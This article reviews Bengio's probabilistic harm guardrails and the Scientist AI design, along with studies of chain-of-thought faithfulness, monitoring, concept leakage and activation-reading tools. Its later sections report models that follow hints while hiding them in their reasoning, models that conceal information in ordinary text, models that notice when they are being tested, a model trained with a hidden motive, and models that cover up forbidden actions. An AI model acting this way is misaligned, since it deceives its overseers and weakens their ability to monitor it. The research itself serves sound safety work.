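They tested the bounds in a small simulated game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten actions, each with a random set of up to ten features. An action's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and actual rewards vary randomly around that average. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so the posterior can be computed exactly. The game lasts up to 25 rounds, but it explodes and ends early if a reward exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit near the average reward of a typical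 game's best action, so the actions most attractive to the agent are also the most dangerous.

A guardrail blocked every action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 games, the researchers compared the two cautious rules with plain averaging and with a guardrail that was given the true theory.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True theory known | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 10% |
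| Plain average | No explosions at low thresholds; at higher ones, many explosions and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Ranking rule, α near 1 | Few actions blocked and many explosions |
| Ranking rule, middling α | Similar to the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Ranking rule, α near 0 | Almost everything blocked, with few explosions and little reward |
| Largest-product rule | About as cautious as the ranking rule with low α |

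Even the guardrail that used the true theory failed at a threshold of 10%, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one. A guardrail that checks actions one at a time therefore needs a much lower threshold than the total risk people are willing to accept.

The experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious rules to plain averaging. Each of the 1,024 lists has a prior of about 0.001, so 90% confidence in the ranking rule requires α below about 0.0001, where the rule blocks nearly everything. At larger values, the rule still overestimated the danger more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the danger when α was large.

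Real problems would be harder because the game allowed exact calculation, while a neural network can only approximate the posterior. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the network's estimates should approach the true posterior as computing power grows, without unlimited data, so a more powerful AI could also be safer. More computing power can reduce the approximation error, but only more data can show which theory is right. The paper also leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

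### Specifying harm

The bounds are one version of a broader approach that David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). As Bengio and colleagues summarize it, the approach uses a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action would violate the specification. The aim is a quantitative guarantee. Testing can't provide one because nobody can test every situation and an AI may behave better when it recognizes a test. In the valve example, the three theories and their posteriors are the world model, "harm" is the specification, and the verifier compares the bound with the operators' threshold. Dalrymple hopes for a stronger verifier and, according to Bengio, proposes that a neural network construct a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts too much harm.

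Critics can object that nobody knows how to write the specification. Engineers can set a numerical limit on pressure in a chemical plant, but no formula separates harmful from harmless advice to a grieving person. Bengio largely agrees in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he says the dominant form of safe-by-design research requires a formula that gives 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. He calls this "essentially impossible" in domains that involve people and society.

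He had been moving away from such formulas since at least February 2024, when he suggested in a post describing harm in ordinary language, for example with the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and letting the AI consider every plausible interpretation of the text in light of human culture. Suppose an AI is about to publish someone's home address. The chance of harm might be 1% if harm means only physical injury, but 90% if it includes loss of privacy. An AI that gives these interpretations probabilities of 60% and 40% would put the overall chance of harm at 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 37%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would block the publication.

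This lets the AI be careful without a formula for exactly what people mean. But the interpretation people intended has to be on the list with a reasonable prior, and a strict rule would let a far-fetched interpretation block ordinary actions. Bengio and colleagues require a source of data about harm but leave its construction to future work.

Keeping several interpretations could prevent one kind of cheating. Suppose one theory defines harm as the harmful event itself, and another defines it as a sensor's record of that event. The two make the same predictions while the sensor works, so data collected during that time can't distinguish them. With a small enough α, the ranking rule very probably keeps both. If tampering with the sensor is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before the sensor's records become misleading.

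Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a world model fully explaining the data will usually be too large to use in these calculations. They would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, but they haven't derived any. They also assume that the system reports its estimates honestly. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues use a formal argument to address a separate question, whether training could give a predictor goals of its own.

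### What the bounds require of a theory

In Bengio and colleagues' proofs, a theory is any probability distribution over observations. The proofs don't involve language, causes or named variables. In the simulated game, the theories are strings of ten zeros and ones. A collection of opaque neural networks would satisfy the same bounds, as long as one of them was correct and the posterior over them was accurate. As with plain averaging, the protection doesn't require theories that people can read.

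However, each theory must also provide a probability of harm. A network that predicts the next frame of a security video has no output for "someone was hurt". A second model could judge whether the predicted scene is harmful. Bengio and colleagues mention a language model as one possibility, though perhaps an unreliable one. Either way, at least one variable has to match what people mean by harm, even if people can't interpret the rest of the theory.

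Readable theories might also help a cautious system block fewer safe actions. If theory C blocks the valve and an engineer can read it, she might find that it assumes a plastic pipe where the plant has a steel one. She could add that fact to the data, and C's posterior would drop sharply. With an opaque theory, she would see only the 60%. Bengio and colleagues did not test this kind of review. If the engineer instead deleted theories that looked wrong to her, she might delete the true one, and the bound would no longer hold.

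## February 2025: The Scientist AI design and what it claims for interpretability

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues combined these ideas into a design with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. The inference machine takes a question X, with any background it needs, and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y. The paper has no equations and reports no experiments with the design, so its interpretability claims are goals supported by arguments.

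### From data to an answer

Suppose fish start dying in a river a few weeks after a tannery opens upstream. The town council wants to know whether closing the tannery would stop the deaths within a year.

The data are water samples, temperatures, dates and things people have written. From these the world model generates theories. Each theory consists of statements, such as "the tannery releases chromium into the river", along with arrows showing which statements directly cause which others. A well-trained world model produces each theory with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. Suppose three theories remain:

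| Theory | Posterior | Chance that closing the tannery stops the deaths | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium from the tannery is killing the fish | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Warm water has lowered the oxygen level | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| A parasite is spreading | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The answer is the sum of the last column, 61%. With millions of theories, nobody could add up the column, so the inference machine learns the answer from simulated cases. For each case, the world model picks a theory, simulates closing the tannery and records what happens to the fish. The deaths stop in about 61 of every 100 cases, so a network trained to predict the outcome learns to output 61%. The council then gets this number almost immediately, but can't see how it was calculated.

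Bengio and colleagues expect the two-part design to reduce the amount of real data needed. The laws of physics can be stated compactly, and a few well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, but predicting how a large molecule behaves from those laws takes enormous computing power. Real data would therefore be needed mainly to find the theories, and the inference machine could learn mostly from simulated cases. They acknowledge that this approach has worked best in games, where programmers supply the rules, and less well when a system has to learn its world model.

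### Probabilities of events and of sentences

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so a sentence's probability depends on both how likely its claim is and how likely people are to phrase it that way. Suppose that 60% of the time a model generates a sentence claiming the tannery is killing the fish, and 40% of the time it generates a denial. If the claim has six equally common phrasings and the denial has only one, each phrasing of the claim has a probability of 10%. The denial is then the most probable sentence, although the model generates the claim more often.

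Scientist AI would instead give probabilities to logical statements, which are either true or false. They can be in ordinary language or in a formal one, and their probability is meant to be separate from the choice of words. This makes it possible to calculate the probability of a whole argument by multiplying the probability of each statement, given that the earlier ones are true:

| Statement | Probability if the statements above it are true |
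|---|---|
| The tannery releases chromium into the river | 0.75 |
| The chromium is killing the fish | 0.80 |
| Closing the tannery would stop the deaths within a year | 0.90 |

The whole argument is right with probability 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the tannery theory contributes 54 of the 61 percentage points. The other 7 come from theories in which the deaths stop for a different reason, so a council that reads only this argument has seen most of the case for the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of the words would only give the chance that someone writes this exact text.

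The calculation can also reveal weak arguments whose individual steps all look convincing. If each of an argument's ten steps is 95% probable given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 60% chance of being right.

The design still needs a way to convert ordinary text into statements, and ordinary text can be ambiguous. In "The plant is killing the fish", the plant could be the tannery or a waterweed. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train a model to turn a text into a probability distribution over sequences of statements, and to turn statements back into text.

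### The work given to GFlowNets

GFlowNets could train the world model to sample its theories, as Deleu and colleagues had done with small causal graphs. Bengio and colleagues also propose using them when the inference machine answers a question, to find short explanations that reduce its uncertainty, similar to how Hu and colleagues sampled chains of reasoning.

Another GFlowNet would propose experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right. The council would learn much more from closing the tannery for a trial period than from counting the dead fish again, because all three theories predict more dead fish but they predict different results from a closure. People would run the experiments after a guardrail had screened out dangerous ones. This would give the system the interventions it needs to learn about causes without having it act in the world itself.

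The design doesn't depend on GFlowNets. The paper mentions other ways to train a network to match a distribution, including diffusion methods. It acknowledges that researchers have tried these methods only on theories that cover a single domain and are short enough for a network far smaller than the leading AI models to write out. A world model that includes rivers, factories and town councils would have to cover far more than the 11 proteins in Deleu and colleagues' work, and the paper offers no evidence that the method would still sample accurately at that scale.

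A larger world model would also be harder to check. Anyone can recompute the score of a small causal graph without trusting the network that produced it. But a theory about the river leaves out most of the world, and calculating how well it fits the data means summing over everything it omits. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the inference machine to estimate this, so an auditor checking the tannery theory's 60% might have to rely on the same opaque network that produced the figure.

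### What the paper promises to readers

Bengio and colleagues call it a core safety requirement that people understand why Scientist AI produces a statement or decision. They promise human-readable theories built from causal mechanisms that each involve only a few statements. The theories would introduce abstract concepts and disentangle causes from one another, an aim that goes back to the 2012 review of representation learning.

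Bengio and his co-authors expect readable theories partly because the prior favours short ones, as scientists do. But a short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed computer file is. Requiring theories to be written as statements in words or mathematics does more to make them readable than favouring short ones.

Their other argument is that limited computing power favours the kinds of concepts people already use. Quantum physics is in principle more accurate than chemistry, but its equations take too long to solve for a large molecule. A network with limited computing power predicts better with chemical theories, so these would get higher posteriors. Biological theories would get higher posteriors for larger living systems for the same reason. But a theory could get too low a posterior just because its consequences are hard to work out, even if it is true and predicts a disaster.

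Each answer would come with a summary of the reasons for it, and a person or another AI could question any part of that summary, as scientists do in peer review. If the council doubted the 75% probability that the tannery releases chromium, the system might reply that the tannery uses chromium salts and that its treatment tank probably failed in April. The council could then ask what supports the claim about the tank, and keep asking until the answers reached recorded data or an estimate that the system could not explain further. Bengio and colleagues aim to design the system for this kind of questioning, and they expect it to work "generally" rather than always.

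The inference machine would stay mostly opaque. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but also judges by intuition where the water will go, and may not be able to put the intuition into words. They promise that explanations will have "internal coherence", measured by the probability that all their statements are true together.

A coherent explanation may not be faithful to how the system reached its answer. The inference machine might have learned its 61% from a pattern in the simulated cases unrelated to chromium, and the chromium argument would still be coherent and quite probable. The argument would be better evidence of how the system reached its answer if the system had to calculate the answer from it. The 2025 design allows this, since an explanation can improve the network's first guess, but doesn't require it.

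Later descriptions differ on whether predictions must pass through a readable explanation. In *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model in words. In the more technical 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues let the network answer either directly or through a set of statements that users can inspect. They also admit that the network might hold beliefs that it can't put into words and that never appear in its explanations.

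### Theories that are too large or too inaccurate

A readable theory of a complicated world might be too long for anyone to inspect. If each statement in an explanation rests on five others, five levels of questions lead to 3,905 supporting statements. A user who questions only one doubtful statement at each level would read just 25 of them, which is practical, but could miss an error in the other 3,880. Having another AI ask the questions would cover more of them, though people would then have to trust it to notice the errors.

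Readable theories might also predict less accurately than opaque networks, which Bengio and colleagues agree perform excellently on new data similar to their training data. They reply that scientific theories are readable and still explain much of the data we have, usually with the help of simulations or other tools that work out what the theories imply. A theory can therefore stay short while the inference machine does the complex computation needed to derive its predictions.

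This reply works best in fields that already have good theories. Where scientists can only fit a large network to the data, Bengio and colleagues would break the problem into many smaller mechanisms, each with a few causes. Some might contain complicated numerical formulas. In the river, the link from chromium to fish deaths might be a simple rule, while the link from weather to water temperature might need a long formula. A person could still see that the weather affects the temperature, and that the temperature affects the fish, without understanding the formula. Bengio and colleagues claim that the smaller mechanisms would be much more interpretable than one large network and predict at least as well, but they cite no direct comparison.

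As a last resort, the world model could use a specialised neural network as a theory by writing out all its parameters. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare because such a theory is very long and so has a tiny prior probability. But enough data can outweigh even a tiny prior. Suppose the opaque theory takes a million more bits to write down than a readable one, and each extra bit halves its prior. If the opaque theory gives each observation twice the probability the readable one does, the two are equally probable after a million observations, and the opaque theory is more probable after that. With plenty of data, a Bayesian system will choose a readable theory only if one predicts nearly as well.

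Some subjects may have no short, readable theory. People can describe a friend's face in a few words, but nobody has written a short set of rules that recognises the friend in any photo. The world model could include the statement "this is Anna" in a readable theory but rely on an opaque network to decide whether it is true of a particular photo. People could then audit an argument about where Anna was on Tuesday, but they couldn't find out why the system mistook someone else for her.

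### Four benefits with different mechanisms

Bengio and colleagues claim four main safety benefits for the design, and only one of them depends entirely on readable hypotheses.

| Claimed benefit | Mechanism | Does it need readable hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|
| People can audit the reasoning | Theories and explanations consist of statements that users can question | Yes |
| The system avoids overconfidence | It averages over all plausible theories | No |
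| It reports what is true instead of imitating people | It treats the truth of a claim as one possible cause of someone making it | Partly |
| It has no goals | Training scores how well it explains fixed data, not what its answers bring about | No |

Averaging over theories handles uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. The network can also be wrong because it has had too little training, which Bengio and colleagues call computational uncertainty. They propose estimating the size of this error and making the guardrail stricter to allow for it, which a system with opaque theories could also do. For example, a guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm should also block an action estimated at 3% if that estimate could be off by 3 percentage points.

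*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) illustrates the difference between truth and imitation with a job candidate who says "I agree with you" in an interview. The candidate may mean it or may just want the job. A language model trained on such text learns what people say in interviews. Scientist AI would record that the candidate said it, then estimate the probability of each possible reason. *Introducing LawZero* compares current models to actors and Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

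Bengio and colleagues argue that telling a language model to make only true statements doesn't solve the problem, because some of the people in its training text lie or make mistakes even after being told to be truthful. Scientist AI avoids this by keeping "the candidate agrees" separate from "the candidate said so". This works even if people can't read the rest of the theory, as long as "agrees" means the same thing in the system as it does to them. If the system used "the candidate agrees" to track whether the candidate sounds polite, its answers would be misleading even if its probabilities were accurate.

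The claim that the system has no goals rests mainly on how it learns. As in the GFlowNet experiments on causal graphs, influencing the world would not improve its training score. The system would also keep no memory between questions. Each question would have one correct probability, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, such as that the tannery both closed and stayed open yesterday. Any answer would satisfy the training objective, so the guardrail should reject the question.

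A theory could also contain a hidden agenda while still explaining the data. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to make this unlikely, because ten extra bits of instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less probable before it is tested against data. Critics dispute whether these measures are enough to prevent goals, and Bengio later told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained the emphasis on non-agentic systems better. Readable explanations could serve as a backup. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that hiding a goal would be harder for a system that must give explicit causal reasons, though this holds only if the system's answers depend on those reasons.

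### The short-term plan, the long-term plan and LawZero

Training Scientist AI from scratch could take years, and dangerous AI agents might arrive sooner. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed working on two plans at once, so that some protection would be ready whenever it was needed.

The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing language model to write short hypotheses about how an action could cause harm, and to use its risk estimates as a guardrail. The researchers would sample these hypotheses by reusing GFlowNet methods they had developed for red-teaming. For example, if an AI agent proposed emptying a company's backup drive, the model might generate the hypothesis that the drive holds the only copy of the payroll records and estimate its probability. A manager could check this hypothesis by looking at the drive.

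The long-term plan is to train a new system from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior, partly on simulated cases from its world model. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give much stronger safety guarantees than fine-tuning a language model, which has already learned to imitate people and may have picked up their goals. The short-term guardrail could therefore offer readable explanations long before it offered the benefits that depend on the new training. Those explanations would come from a model that its designers consider "not perfectly reliable". In 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the new approach would require changes only to the training objective and data processing, and would not take a decade.

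Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to carry out this research. In its founding statement, LawZero (2025) says it was created to develop AI that is safe by design, in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in the leading models. It chose to be a nonprofit to protect its work from commercial and government pressure. LawZero, which Mila had incubated, started with more than 15 researchers. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) put its initial funding at $30 million, from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and one of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. LawZero planned to use Scientist AI first as a guardrail for AI agents. Bengio also wanted to show that society does not have to rely on such agents to benefit from AI, which he called a false choice in Time's *The Most-Cited Computer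 Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

The founding statement says that Scientist AI would give truthful answers based on "transparent externalized reasoning", and LawZero's research page now describes the system's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable". The 2025 paper supports a narrower claim, that users could audit the theories and the stated reasons but generally not how the network arrives at its exact probabilities.

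## 2023–2026: Tests of whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Most current language models can write a chain of thought, a series of readable steps, before they answer. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether a system's readable reasons are the ones that produced its answer, a question the 2025 design left open. These tests are the closest available evidence on readable hypotheses, but they don't test Bengio's design. Language models are trained to imitate text and to give answers that earn a reward, whereas Scientist AI's training would score its statements for truth.

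### Adding a hint that changes the answer

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice chemistry question. A researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, and the model switches to C. The hint is the only difference between the two runs, so it probably caused the switch. If the chain of thought discusses only chemistry, it has left out the likely reason for the answer.

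In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models from nine developers, all but one with publicly available weights. The models answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, one of the five hints written in words changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought from these runs acknowledged relying on the hint.

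| Hint | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

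The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The results depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. When Young counted any chain containing a phrase such as "professor said", 97.3% of the chains acknowledged the professor. The figure was 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the professor, include a plan to work out the answer independently, and still end with C.

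Some switches may also have happened by chance. The sixth hint only reordered the options, yet it moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If small changes to a prompt do this by chance at a similar rate, about 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row had nothing to do with the hint. Leaving them out would raise that row's rate from 35.5% to about 50%, which is still low.

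Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern of positions. The cues changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the test for newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using the six kinds of hint that Young later borrowed. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so more detail didn't mean an explanation was more faithful.

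Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. In one hint, Chen and colleagues hid the grader's expected answer in computer code, while Young stated it in plain English. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025.

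*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with the hint mentioned in only 20.7% of 1,908 trials. But some of these hints may not have affected the answer, and leaving out a hint that had no effect is not a failure. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the model had noticed the hint, the answer was yes 99.4% of the time. That doesn't show that the hint influenced the original answer, since a model can find the hint by rereading the prompt.

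### What reaches the user

Many reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 similar cases by where the hint appeared. It appeared only in the working text in 55.4% of cases, in both the working text and the text a user would see in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Most of the omissions a user would see therefore happened when the model shortened its reasoning. This matters for Scientist AI because its users would normally start with a summary, which can leave out the decisive reason even if the full record contains it.

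Researchers can also edit the written reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting a piece of reasoning reliably changed the models' answers. This shows that the written steps helped produce the answers, as a faithful explanation requires. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models rarely mentioned the inserted reasoning, especially when it was extreme, so asking a system for its reasons afterwards can give a worse account than reading the steps it used.

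### Unfaithful or only incomplete

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu, Bengio and colleagues argue that chains of thought can mislead readers and are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". They are not sufficient because a convincing one can leave out what drove the answer, as the hint experiments show, and not necessary because researchers can study a model in other ways, such as changing its internal parts. Another co-author, Damiano Fornasiere, later co-wrote LawZero's overview of Scientist AI.

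*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A network combines many influences at once, and a text that presents them one after another has to leave some out. If a doctor diagnoses flu from a fever, a cough and an outbreak at the patient's school, but mentions only the fever and cough, the explanation is incomplete, but both of the reasons it gives contributed to the diagnosis.

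Chains of thought look more faithful in other tests. Lanham and colleagues cut them short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Young recounts that the effect varied a lot between tasks, so the same model can depend on its written steps in one task and hardly at all in another. Zaman and Srivastava compared several measures on questions that require combining facts. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed another test of faithfulness.

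They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had a larger computing budget for answering. A model can use a larger budget to write several chains for the same question. If each chain independently has a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten will mention it. This could help an investigator find out what influences a model, but a user normally gets one answer from one chain, which has a 75% chance of omitting the hint.

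Whether an explanation is incomplete or unfaithful matters less when it omits the decisive reason. If a model approves a loan because the applicant's postcode resembles those of past customers, its written reasoning might mention only income. Income may well have influenced the decision, and the explanation may pass some tests of faithfulness, but a bank that relied on it to check for discrimination would still miss the problem.

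### Reasoning as evidence for a monitor

Bengio also co-authored *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025), which recommends that developers read chains of thought for signs of planned misbehaviour. FirstPrinciples describes this as a shift from monitoring outputs to monitoring the process behind them, and lists Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety among the other co-authors. The two papers are compatible because a chain of thought can contain a warning without explaining everything about an action.

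Suppose an AI agent carries out 1,000 tasks, ten of them harmful, and its reasoning reveals the harm in six of the ten. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags those six and also wrongly flags 1% of the 990 harmless tasks, or about ten. A person can then find the six by checking only 16 cases. The other four harmful tasks are among the 984 that the monitor passes. The monitor is clearly worth having, but it lowers the chance that an unflagged task is harmful only from 1% to 0.4%, so a task isn't guaranteed to be safe just because its reasoning shows no sign of harm.

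Korbak and colleagues are optimistic mainly because a model can do only limited computation before it writes the next word. On a hard task, it has to use its written text as working memory, as a person writes down the intermediate results of a long multiplication. Planning a complicated cyberattack may require many such steps, but following a hint requires none, so hints are unusually easy to leave out. The hint experiments may therefore underestimate how much a monitor would detect in the most dangerous cases.

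The kinds of hints the models acknowledged give some further support for monitoring. In Young's results, the reasoning acknowledged hints about unauthorized access more than twice as often as hints about an earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

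Training can weaken this advantage. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers that exploited a hint, and the models learned to exploit it while mentioning it less than 2% of the time. Korbak and colleagues warn that this makes monitoring fragile. If developers also penalized suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to leave out the suspicious words and behave as before. Roger and Greenblatt found that models can hide information in text that looks ordinary.

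Newer models also rely less on written steps. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument from working memory still applies to tasks that are hard enough, but fewer tasks are that hard as models improve. This trend is a stronger reason to worry about future monitoring than the omission rates for older models.

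### Labels that carry extra information

Scientist AI's explanations would consist of separate statements, each with a probability, and the network could base its answer on them. The closest existing systems are concept bottleneck models, which predict only from readable concepts. Their concepts can contain information that the labels don't mention, which researchers call leakage, just as the variable labelled "sports" also carried information about gender.

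Suppose a model has to tell two species of bird apart, and its only concept is "long beak". Half the birds in each species have long beaks, so the concept is useless for the task and the model should be right 50% of the time. But the model passes on a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

| Bird | Score for "long beak", species 1 | Score for "long beak", species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long beak | 0.98 | 0.93 |
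| Short beak | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, so an audit of the concept would find no errors. But a later stage of the network could learn to tell 0.98 from 0.93 and 0.07 from 0.02, which would let it identify the species every time. The score contains one bit of information about the species, while the true concept contains none. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses this kind of gap to measure leakage about the task. The paper also describes leakage between concepts, as when the score for "long beak" contains information about wing colour.

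Leakage also interferes with corrections. If a model assigns "long beak" a value of 0.07 for a bird that has one, a person who changes the value to 1 corrects it but also erases the information about the species hidden in it. The prediction may then get worse even though the correction was right. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes leakage as harming both interpretability and the ability to intervene.

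*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment of this kind, using artificial data with two classes and concepts that, by design, contained no information about the class. A standard model that passed on a score for each concept still classified the data with high accuracy, which could only come from leakage. When the researchers rounded each score to yes or no before passing it on, accuracy fell to near 0.5, the rate for guessing.

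Leakage can occur even when training doesn't reward a network for putting extra task-relevant information into its concept scores, as learning the concepts and the task together does. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) tested networks that learned the concepts before anyone had specified a task. Their scores still contained much more information than the concepts did, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the later task. This happens because a score reflects how strongly an input resembles the training examples, and that resemblance depends on many features other than the one in the label.

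Rounding also throws away legitimate uncertainty. A beak half hidden by a leaf should get a score near 0.5, but rounding forces it to yes or no. To preserve this uncertainty, the 2022 researchers ran the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounded the concepts in each run and averaged the final predictions. On data with ambiguous concepts, this was more accurate than rounding once, and it didn't bring back the leakage.

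*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that preventing leakage can also reduce accuracy substantially when the list of concepts is too short for the task. Bengio's design would extend the list by generating new statements for each question. This could reduce the need for leakage, but only for missing information that can be put into words.

### Reading internal activity directly

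If written reasoning leaves things out, researchers can examine the network's internal activity directly. Lindsey gives the decline in monitorability as one reason Anthropic has recently focused on tools for doing this. The company also needs these tools to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

One of these tools translates a language model's internal activity into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the list of numbers that the model computes at one point in a text and describes it in words. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that description and estimates the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when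 the estimates are close to the originals.

The reconstructor can recover the numbers only if the description contains information about them. But the training goal doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from normal language. The finished system recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the numbers, up from 30 to 40% after the summary training.

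The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's internal activity. About half the time, the model's line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, but the 50% success rate suggests that the description captured only part of the plan.

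The tool can find things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a safety test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Claude never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but 16% of the descriptions of its internal activity did. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, descriptions mentioned a test for 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against the truth, but they fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as expected if the descriptions track something real.

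In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to find it. Without access to the training data that had created the motive, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The descriptions are also sometimes false. According to one, a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", but it didn't. People can check such a claim against the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens (words or word pieces) for each point in a text. At 200 tokens each, describing every point in a 10,000-token transcript would take two million tokens, whereas the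 chain of thought is already written.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about studying the network's own units without a second model to describe them. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99 to 100% of them. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in much larger language models are also understandable. Even if that is right, understanding single neurons is only a step towards explaining how billions of them produced one answer.

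### If training scored the statements for truth

Scoring statements for truth would help users detect invented justifications. A language model that has followed the professor's hint may support C with a false claim about chemistry, because the claim makes the answer look well reasoned. A system that estimates probabilities accurately would show the user that the claim is probably false.

Such a system could also handle the hint itself better. Suppose it gives answer B a probability of 70% and the other three answers 10% each. A professor who is right 40% of the time on questions this hard, and whose errors are spread evenly, favours C. By Bayes' rule, the probability of C rises only to 0.04 ÷ 0.22, or 18%, and B stays ahead at 64%. If the professor were right 80% of the time, C would rise to 57%, and switching to it would be correct. The system would weigh the professor's opinion as evidence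 according to its reliability, and would have no reason to agree out of politeness. This depends on training that separates what people assert from what is true, which Bengio and colleagues set out in 2026.

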